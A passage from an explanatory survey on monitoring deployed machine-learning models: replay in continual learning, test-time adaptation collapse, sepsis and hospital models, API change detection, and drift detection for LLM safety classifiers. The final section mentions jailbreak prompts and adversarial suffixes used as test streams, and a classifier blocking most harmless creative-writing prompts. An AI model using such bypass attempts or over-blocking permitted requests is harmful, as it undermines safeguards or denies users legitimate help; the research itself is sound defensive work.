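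Replaying old data recovered most of the performance on past years that was lost by training on new data alone. With longer training, replay came within about a point of retraining from scratch on every measure, using 2.7 times less computation. Limiting the old data to the size of one year's new data lowered performance by little more than a point. Starting from the old weights also helped. On a smaller set of Flickr photos, continued training with full replay reached 29.3% on ImageNet, compared with 5.2% when training started from scratch each year with the same computation.

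Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, studied language models with 3 billion weights, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. The replay method that did best on general web text split each month's training equally between new and old text, and made smaller weight updates as the months went by. They compared it with a series of models trained from scratch about every two years.

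The table shows the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher than that model's. The last three columns use text from around the time of each model's latest training data.

| Training method | Tokens (billions) | Web text, past months | Web text, current month | Maths answers | PyTorch manuals |
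|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.030 | −0.002 |
| EWC | 440 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| Half replay | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | −0.019 | 0.070 |
| From scratch every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | −0.028 | 0.057 |

Half replay, in which half of the training data for each update is old, nearly matched the series of retrained models on old web text and beat it on current text, using 2.6 times less computation. Part of its advantage on current text comes from monthly updates, since the retrained models could be almost two years out of date. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced forgetting much less than replay did.

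Replay helped with mathematics, which changes slowly, but hurt predictions of the manuals for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, after much of the replayed text was written. The retrained series also averaged higher on 22 general tests, at 50.6 against 49.3 for half replay.

The best share of old data to use in each update depends on how many times the model is updated. Replaying every period equally worked well over seven years in *TiC-CLIP*, but by the 114th month in *TiC-LM*, less than 1% of the training was on new text.

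### Test-time adaptation and collapse

Test-time adaptation needs no labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjust a network to make its predictions more confident, by minimising their entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c. For two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% give an entropy of 0.67, and 90% and 10% give 0.33. On undamaged and mildly damaged images, confident predictions are more often right, so increasing confidence can increase accuracy.

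Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal features. For each batch of inputs, it recalculates the features' means and standard deviations and makes predictions. It then adjusts a scale and a shift for each feature to reduce the entropy of those predictions, and uses the new values on the next batch. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

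On badly corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating the means and standard deviations alone cut it to 17.3%, so most of the gain came from that step rather than from minimising entropy. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Entropy is lowest when a model is certain, whether or not it is right. Repeated updates to lower entropy can therefore reinforce mistakes until the model gives nearly every input the same label. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested this on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruption changed gradually while the difficulty stayed constant. On the easiest streams, the unadapted network was right 34.1% of the time and Tent was right 3.9% of the time. Of the existing methods that keep adjusting a model's weights, only EATA,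 which penalises changes to important weights much as EWC does, remained more accurate than the unadapted network. When the network was a vision transformer, EATA was also less accurate than no adaptation.

A short trial can miss a collapse in accuracy. ETA, which is EATA without the penalty, looked stable on an earlier benchmark, with 43.8% accuracy, but averaged 1.1% on the new medium-difficulty streams, which are ten times as long.

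Press and colleagues got the best average result by restoring the original weights every 1,000 batches, which gave 49.3% on the easiest streams. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that the best interval probably differs between applications. It also found long-run decline on shifts other than artificial corruption.

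### Monitoring a model that adapts without labels

Adaptation complicates monitoring because updating the model's weights also changes its confidence. Tent is designed to lower the model's uncertainty, so a fixed confidence threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs even if accuracy were falling.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, address this by updating the threshold after every adaptation. They run the adapted model on 1,000 labelled examples from the training distribution and choose the uncertainty threshold λ_k that best separates large losses from small ones. They then use the share of new inputs above the threshold to put a lower bound on the running risk:

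running risk ≥ τ((1/t) Σ_k P(u_k > λ_k) − P(u_0 > λ_0, z_0 ≤ τ))

Here u_k is the adapted model's uncertainty at step k, and τ is the threshold between small and large losses. The subtracted term is the probability that the original model flags a familiar case with a small loss z_0. The monitor allows for sampling error and uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to decide when to raise an alarm.

The bound assumes that the rate of false flags in deployment is no higher than the rate of false flags on familiar data plus the rate of large losses that the monitor misses in deployment. This is weaker than the assumption by Amoukou and colleagues, because it allows extra false flags in deployment, up to the rate of missed large losses. Checking it still requires labels from the new data.

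Schirmer and colleagues allowed the error rate to rise by 5 percentage points and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. Under severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested. It raised no alarm on unshifted photos or on later satellite images, where errors increased but remained within the tolerance. When they made Tent collapse by using a very high learning rate, the monitor also detected the collapse.

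When the monitor relied on uncertainty, it missed severe shifts for methods that adapt only a network's last layer. Using each input's distance from the nearest class centre instead gave a tighter bound. Like other label-free methods, neither measure would detect a pure concept shift.

### When the adapter and the monitor share data

Some systems adapt using labels that arrive after each prediction, and a monitor can track the errors those labels reveal. In October 2026, Han, Li and colleagues tested such a design in *The Premise Is the Problem*. A statistical filter corrected a frozen model's forecasts, a conformal test martingale monitored the filter's errors, and an alarm triggered a protective response. They used three forecasting models and five data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather.

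Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, and one unusual value affected 96 scores in a row. Even if the noise at each step is independent, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96. The scores are therefore not exchangeable, and Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated 60 streams with no change to detect and gave the scorer the true parameters. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about three streams should trigger an alarm. Two or three did when each forecast had fresh noise, but 58 or 59 did when the forecasts had overlapping targets.

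Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in this simulation. It also greatly reduced alarms on the real streams, but the guarantee doesn't hold there because real errors can stay correlated for longer. Even the frozen models' errors triggered the martingale in all 45 runs, so dependence in the data was enough to cause alarms without adaptation. Adaptation can add more false alarms. In another simulation, the martingale's scores changed because the filter's noise estimate was still settling, and this triggered an alarm even though there was no drift.

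The filter can also hide a real change by adapting to it. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change and ran a related betting-based detector for 960 steps. The detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen model's errors, but in none when it monitored the adapted model's errors. Monitoring a frozen copy therefore helps, although dependence between errors still undermines the detector's guarantee.

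The response to an alarm included resetting the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty, which turned a brief disturbance in the weather data into runaway errors. When labels arrived immediately, removing the reset cut the number of runs with runaway errors from 60 to 1 out of 450. A gentler response with a limit on how fast the filter could relearn had the same result. When labels were delayed, runaway errors were rare with or without the reset.

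In practice, labels can't be available immediately, because a forecast's targets lie in the future. Under two realistic feedback schemes, the filter's forecasts were worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. Another adaptation method, ORCA, beat the frozen models on all the streams except weather, so this result does not apply to every adaptation method. An operator can check whether adaptation helps by scoring both the frozen and adapted forecasts as the true values arrive.

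## Monitoring medical models in hospitals

The outcome a hospital model predicts can take weeks to occur, and the model's warnings can change that outcome. Hospitals keep detailed records, so researchers can often work out afterwards how well a model performed and when it got worse.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record software for hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites.

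Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model caught just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between hospitals was due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

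The Michigan result shows poor transfer rather than drift, because the study does not show that the model ever worked well at that hospital. If the AUC was already 0.63 in the first month after installation and stayed there, a monitor that used that month as its reference would have raised no alarm. To catch poor transfer, a hospital has to test the model on its own patients before launch or compare the model's performance with a fixed limit.

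Part of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined rather than from a shift, since a model's measured accuracy on the same patients can change with the definition. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from his university, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes.

According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a hospital had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic because the system could not adapt to the changed mix of patients.

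### Results for the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. They set the threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

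| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The right threshold still depends on the hospital, however. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

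The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for at most about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

### A change of record system

Software changes can make a model less accurate even when the patient population stays the same. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, using models that predicted from the first 24 hours of each stay whether the patient would die in intensive care. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system with one that gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

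A model trained on the old codes receives empty columns after such a change. Nestor and colleagues compared these raw codes with a version in which experts had grouped the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so both codes for heart rate fed the same column. They retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the following year. The table gives the average AUC and the largest drop from the first test year.

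| Model | Average, raw codes | Average, grouped | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM network | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D network | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining did not quickly restore the performance of models that used raw codes, presumably because most of their training data still came from the old system. Only GRU-D, which is designed to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data. A random split would have hidden the problem, since it gave the random forest an AUC of 0.82 on raw codes.

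A hospital could notice this kind of failure before outcomes were known, because a daily count of missing values would show that item 211 had stopped arriving. Grouping the codes takes expert work, however, and the experts would have to repeat it for each new record system.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tracked a model's performance and inputs through the start of the pandemic. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken at a hospital group in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. A neural network was used to detect 14 conditions in each image. The drift detector combined features of the images with the network's outputs and used MMD to compare 500 recent images with 500 older ones.

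The network's average AUC stayed about the same through the first wave of COVID-19. The detector flagged one shift after the wave began and another after it ended, both with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor indicator of drift and that hospitals should monitor inputs too. But an operator who wants alarms only for harmful shifts could call these false alarms, because the network ranked patients about as well as before.

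Average AUC may have missed some harm, though. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the network could keep its score without being able to identify the new disease. Averaging can also hide changes in the scores for single conditions. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for some conditions moved more. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a shift could affect that software too.

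In other artificial shifts, the researchers replaced some of the new images with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined test detected a shift when 5% of the images were replaced with ones from patients aged 18 to 35, which roughly doubled that group's share. For patients over 65, who were already 62% of the total, 30% had to be replaced. With 500 images, the test did not detect extra male patients even when 50% were replaced. It detected them at 40% with 4,000 X-rays, which a small clinic might need months to collect.

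Monitoring inputs can also show that an audit no longer represents the hospital's patients. Suppose a hospital checks the model's predictions for 90 men and 10 women every month to match its patient population, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the proportions of men and women reverse, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but an audit with the old quotas still gives 9.2%.

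### Harmful shifts in Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, examined which shifts reduced performance. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. A neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts, they applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the network's outputs.

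It detected differences between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and between patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals and all other patients. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It found no shift between men and women, or when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first lockdown.

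Subasri and colleagues report that the detected shifts lowered at least one measure of performance, but the effects varied across patient groups. After the changes in blood testing, AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the change in BNP testing, it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. When a model was moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, its AUC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. An operator would have to decide which of these measures matters before calling that shift harmful or benign.

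They also simulated updating the model after each alarm, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. They report that during the pandemic, the updated model's AUC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. This is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had reached 0.87, the highest AUC the study reports for any group of diagnoses, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing. By contrast, the similar model on which Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M barely got worse during the pandemic.

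### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

All these comparisons assume that the recorded outcome shows whether the prediction was right. That assumption fails when clinicians act on the prediction. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients a month into two groups:

1. It gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating and flags them. It gives the other 900 a 2% risk. Both figures are correct for patients who receive only standard care.
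2. Without extra treatment, 40 flagged patients and 18 others would deteriorate. Counting each flagged patient who stays well and each unflagged patient who deteriorates as an error, the model is wrong about 60 + 18 = 78 patients, or 7.8%.
3. Clinicians treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the bad outcomes. Now only 10 flagged patients deteriorate.
4. The records show 90 false warnings instead of 60, and the error rate rises to 10.8%.

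The model is as accurate as before and has helped to save 30 patients from deteriorating, but a monitor with a tolerance of two points would eventually raise an alarm. Retraining on these records could harm patients, because the new model would predict a 10% risk for such patients and might stop flagging them. Without the extra treatment, the number who deteriorate would return to 40. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) warns that a model can invalidate its own predictions in this way.

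Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The 2026 test of Epic's model counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt the culture and antibiotics, so a false alarm in a patient with organ failure from another cause may be recorded as a correct warning. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that the rate of sepsis had not changed significantly since the new version's launch, which makes a large effect less likely. However, the old version had already been producing alerts, so the earlier rate was also subject to feedback.

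### Monitoring patients who received standard care

A risk model's prediction can lead clinicians to give a patient extra treatment, which may change the outcome the model predicted. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect performativity and analyses ways to monitor models despite it. A simple option is to monitor only patients who received standard care, because extra treatment could not have changed their outcomes.

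The overall error rate among untreated patients can still mislead. In the example, suppose clinicians at first treat half of the flagged patients. The untreated group then contains 50 flagged patients, 30 of whom stay well, and 900 others, 18 of whom deteriorate. The error rate is 48/950, or 5.1%. If clinicians come to trust the model and treat 90% of flagged patients, the rate falls to 24/910, or 2.6%, even though the model has not changed. If trust later drops to its earlier level, the error rate roughly doubles and could cause a false alarm. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a change in trust alone pushed the false-alarm rate of a simple CUSUM monitor far above its intended level.

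Inverse weighting can correct for the missing patients, as it does for missing labels in a random audit. When clinicians treat 90% of flagged patients, each untreated one counts as ten, and the estimate returns to 7.8%. But the hospital has to know each patient's probability of going untreated, which changes with how much clinicians trust the model. If clinicians treat everyone the model flags, no untreated flagged patients remain to be weighted. Even when Feng and colleagues supplied the true probabilities, inverse weighting detected nothing in their simulation where trust was high. A hospital cannot ethically solve this by withholding treatment from some high-risk patients at random.

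Feng and colleagues instead monitor how often untreated patients with a given predicted risk deteriorate. In the example, 40% of untreated flagged patients deteriorate whether 50 or 10 go untreated, so a change in trust does not affect this rate. Let f(X) be the predicted risk, A the treatment decision (0 for standard care), Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome the patient would have under standard care. The approach works under either of two assumptions.

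**Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment:

Y(0) ⊥ A | f(X)

This assumption holds if clinicians base their decisions only on the prediction. If they also consider age, for example, the monitor can compare patients of the same age and predicted risk. The assumption fails if they respond to something the records lack, such as how ill a patient looks.

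**Constant selection bias.** Clinicians may use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time:

E[Y(0) | f(X) = q] − E[Y | f(X) = q, A = 0] = h(q)

Here h(q) can differ between levels of risk q but can't change from month to month. Suppose 40% of all flagged patients would deteriorate under standard care, but clinicians treat the ones who look sickest, so only 30% of the untreated ones deteriorate. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 40%, the risk for all flagged patients under standard care must have risen to 50%. The assumption fails if clinicians change how they choose whom to treat, perhaps because they have noticed the model getting worse. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a change at the same time as the model's decline, the monitor's power dropped by 30%.

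The same approach extends to models that predict a separate outcome for each treatment. The monitor compares predictions with outcomes within each treatment group, and the assumptions must hold for every treatment.

Feng and colleagues use a version of CUSUM that adds up departures from the earlier relation between predicted risk and outcomes. The method simulates outcomes as if nothing had changed and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of the simulated sequences cross it. Detection generally takes longer when clinicians trust the model more, because fewer high-risk patients go untreated. Trust makes little difference if the predictions also get worse for low-risk patients, who mostly receive standard care.

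They tested the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019 with a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%, and the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020. The cause is uncertain, because the pandemic had changed who had surgery and the anaesthesia department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. A model that retrained after every ten patients triggered no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. An AUC of 0.59 is only a little better than guessing, so a calibration monitor can raise no alarm even when a model is barely useful.

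*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) also uses causal inference to evaluate models whose warnings lead to treatment.

### Regulation and hospital practice

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health Canada included monitoring deployed models in their principles of good machine learning practice. According to *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026), the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Developers face conditional authorisation and duties to monitor their products after launch.

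Some American rules are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to monitor them after they reach the market. The paper imposes no duties. In October the agency listed AI among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

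The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central system for tracking their performance in use, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). The agency has hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop one. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

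*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation, and that few organisations fund or require it. Responsibility for monitoring is also often unclear. The interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) examines this problem. When an outcome takes a long time to observe, a hospital can track an earlier substitute. For example, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests checking a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days.

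Replacing a weak model can also take years. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new sepsis model and more than 100 were still using the original.

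## Monitoring language models and the classifiers that guard them

Errors are harder to count for a large language model than for a sepsis model, whose scores can be checked against hospital records that later show who had sepsis. A language model returns free text, and many different answers to the same question can be good, so there is often no single correct label to compare against. Users also keep bringing new tasks, so the inputs may never settle into a stable distribution.

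Most companies that build on a language model reach it through an API, a connection to a provider's servers, and the provider can change the model without notice. If an application gets worse, either the inputs or the model may have changed. Black-box shift detection relies on a fixed model, so a change in outputs must come from the inputs. An operator can instead keep the inputs fixed by sending a hosted model the same prompts every week. If the distribution of answers changes, the hosted model has changed.

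### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For one set, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime, was prime or composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the level of guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Although the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, the June version of GPT-4 gave only an answer. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called 98.7% of the numbers composite.

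The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that this made a change in the model's usual answer look like a loss of ability. It reported a further test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version still almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was good at telling the two apart.

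Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The reply used only numbers with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and more than half are even, so the March version could get many of them right easily. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6%, so the instruction added 24 points. In June it added almost nothing, which suggests that most of the drop came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction.

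A change in a model's usual behavior can still do harm. The June version of GPT-4 also added ordinary text around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted such answers as failures because they would not run unedited. A programmer can copy out the code, but a program that runs the answer automatically will fail.

### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

Those two versions had different names, so anyone could see that they were different models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, look for changes that a provider has not announced. Their test compares answers from the API with answers from a reference, which can be the published weights of an open model or the same API at an earlier date. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that counts the positions where two answers y and y′ to the same prompt have the same token, a word or part of a word:

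k(y,y′) = Σ_i 1[y_i = y′_i]

If each word is a token, "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat lay on a mat" match in four of six positions. If two sources use the same model, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from the same source.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with a hidden watermark and on quantised models, which store their weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each a version of one of Meta's Llama models served by a commercial provider. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different model would.

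However, a difference in text is a poor measure of how much accuracy has changed. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found that the MMD test's power stayed below 20% for quantised versions of smaller models, and that the serving software alone could make two copies of the same model look different.

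Newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in varying batches. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over N requests before and after a possible change, giving a and a′, and calculates

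S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − a′_i|

over the n tokens that appear. Shuffling the requests gives a p-value, as with MMD. On 290 altered versions of five small models, this had an AUC of 0.92 for telling altered models from originals, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing and 0.88 for a set of algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $146 and $332. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

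The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change that few users would notice. Over more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, it flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed any. In at least one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer. Such an alarm is best used to trigger a more expensive test on the operator's own tasks.

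Two methods need only the text of a model's answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that its method costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives and was tested on 131 endpoints. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeat a fixed set of prompts and combine the p-values over time to identify stable periods. They found that the same model was more stable with some providers than with others.

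### Faults that the provider's own checks missed

Providers can also make a model worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

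The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had sent 1,000 benchmark questions through the same route, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the fault had made all eight answers wrong, the score would have dropped by 0.8 percentage points, less than the standard error of about one point for a model that gets 90% right. An outside monitor that sent one request an hour would have had an 18% chance of encountering the fault at least once in a day.

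A load balancing change on August 29 made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users were affected far more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups usually did too.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the faults. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so final scores barely moved. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. User complaints eventually prompted the investigation. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed more sensitive evaluations, which it said it would run continuously on the production systems.

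In 2026 the software around the model caused similar complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that affected its programming agent, Claude Code, but not the API. On March 4 the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort to reduce delays. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. A second change, on March 26, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning a single time after an hour of inactivity. A bug cleared it at every turn, which, in Anthropic's explanation quoted by Willison (2026), made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive".

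The three changes to Claude Code reached different users at different times, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes, so users' complaints were hard to connect. A monitor that sent fixed prompts to the API would not have detected the problem, because the model there was unchanged. To catch such a fault, the operator has to test the whole product, including long sessions with pauses.

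### Changes in what users send

Many providers place a safety classifier in front of a language model to score how likely each prompt is to be harmful. The classifier's inputs change as users raise new topics and find new ways to evade it, and providers rarely get labels in time to count its errors. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether the classifier's scores alone can reveal a shift.

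The study used two small classifiers built on the DeBERTa language model and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish, or known attempts to bypass safety rules. A KS test compared the last 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold from the largest KS distances in 50 streams without a shift.

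In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm came after the shift began and there was no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The other runs all had false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 40 prompts, but it varied by classifier and shift. Llama Guard's monitor took 94 prompts to detect Singlish and 28 to detect prompts with adversarial suffixes, while the monitor for one of the DeBERTa classifiers took 32 and 37.

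False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. To avoid setting a threshold for each classifier, Leong also tried a conformal test martingale. It compares each score with 500 frozen reference scores to get a p-value, p, and multiplies a bettor's wealth by 0.3·p^(−0.7). A new bettor starts at every prompt, and the latest 50 stay active. The alarm, set at the 5% level, sounds when any active bettor's wealth reaches 1,000, which can happen after four consecutive p-values of 0.01.

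The martingale's false-alarm rate was at most 1%, but the test streams reused the same 500 reference scores, so the rate on new prompts could be higher. The formal argument for the martingale covers only 50 prompts at a time. The method was also less sensitive in a simulation where the share of shifted prompts in traffic rose gradually to a fixed level. The table shows the percentage of shifts each method detected.

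| Classifier | Share of shifted prompts | Martingale | KS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 15% | 40 | 83 |
| DeBERTa | 20% | 80 | 100 |
| Llama Guard | 15% | 0 | 73 |
| Llama Guard | 20% | 13 | 97 |
| Llama Guard | 30% | 57 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma | 15% | 7 | 67 |
| ShieldGemma | 20% | 30 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 77 | 100 |

With real DeBERTa scores for paraphrased prompts, the martingale did slightly better than the KS test, so it is not settled which test is better for that classifier. Another betting test lost its apparent advantage over the KS test at detecting weak shifts when Leong gave both tests the same 500 reference scores.

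When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator would have to reset the threshold whenever the normal mix changes, and could then mistakenly include a harmful shift in the reference data.

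The mixed traffic also excluded every prompt that the classifier had scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. If those prompts were harmless, a rise in creative writing would be a harmful shift, because the classifier would block most of the new requests.

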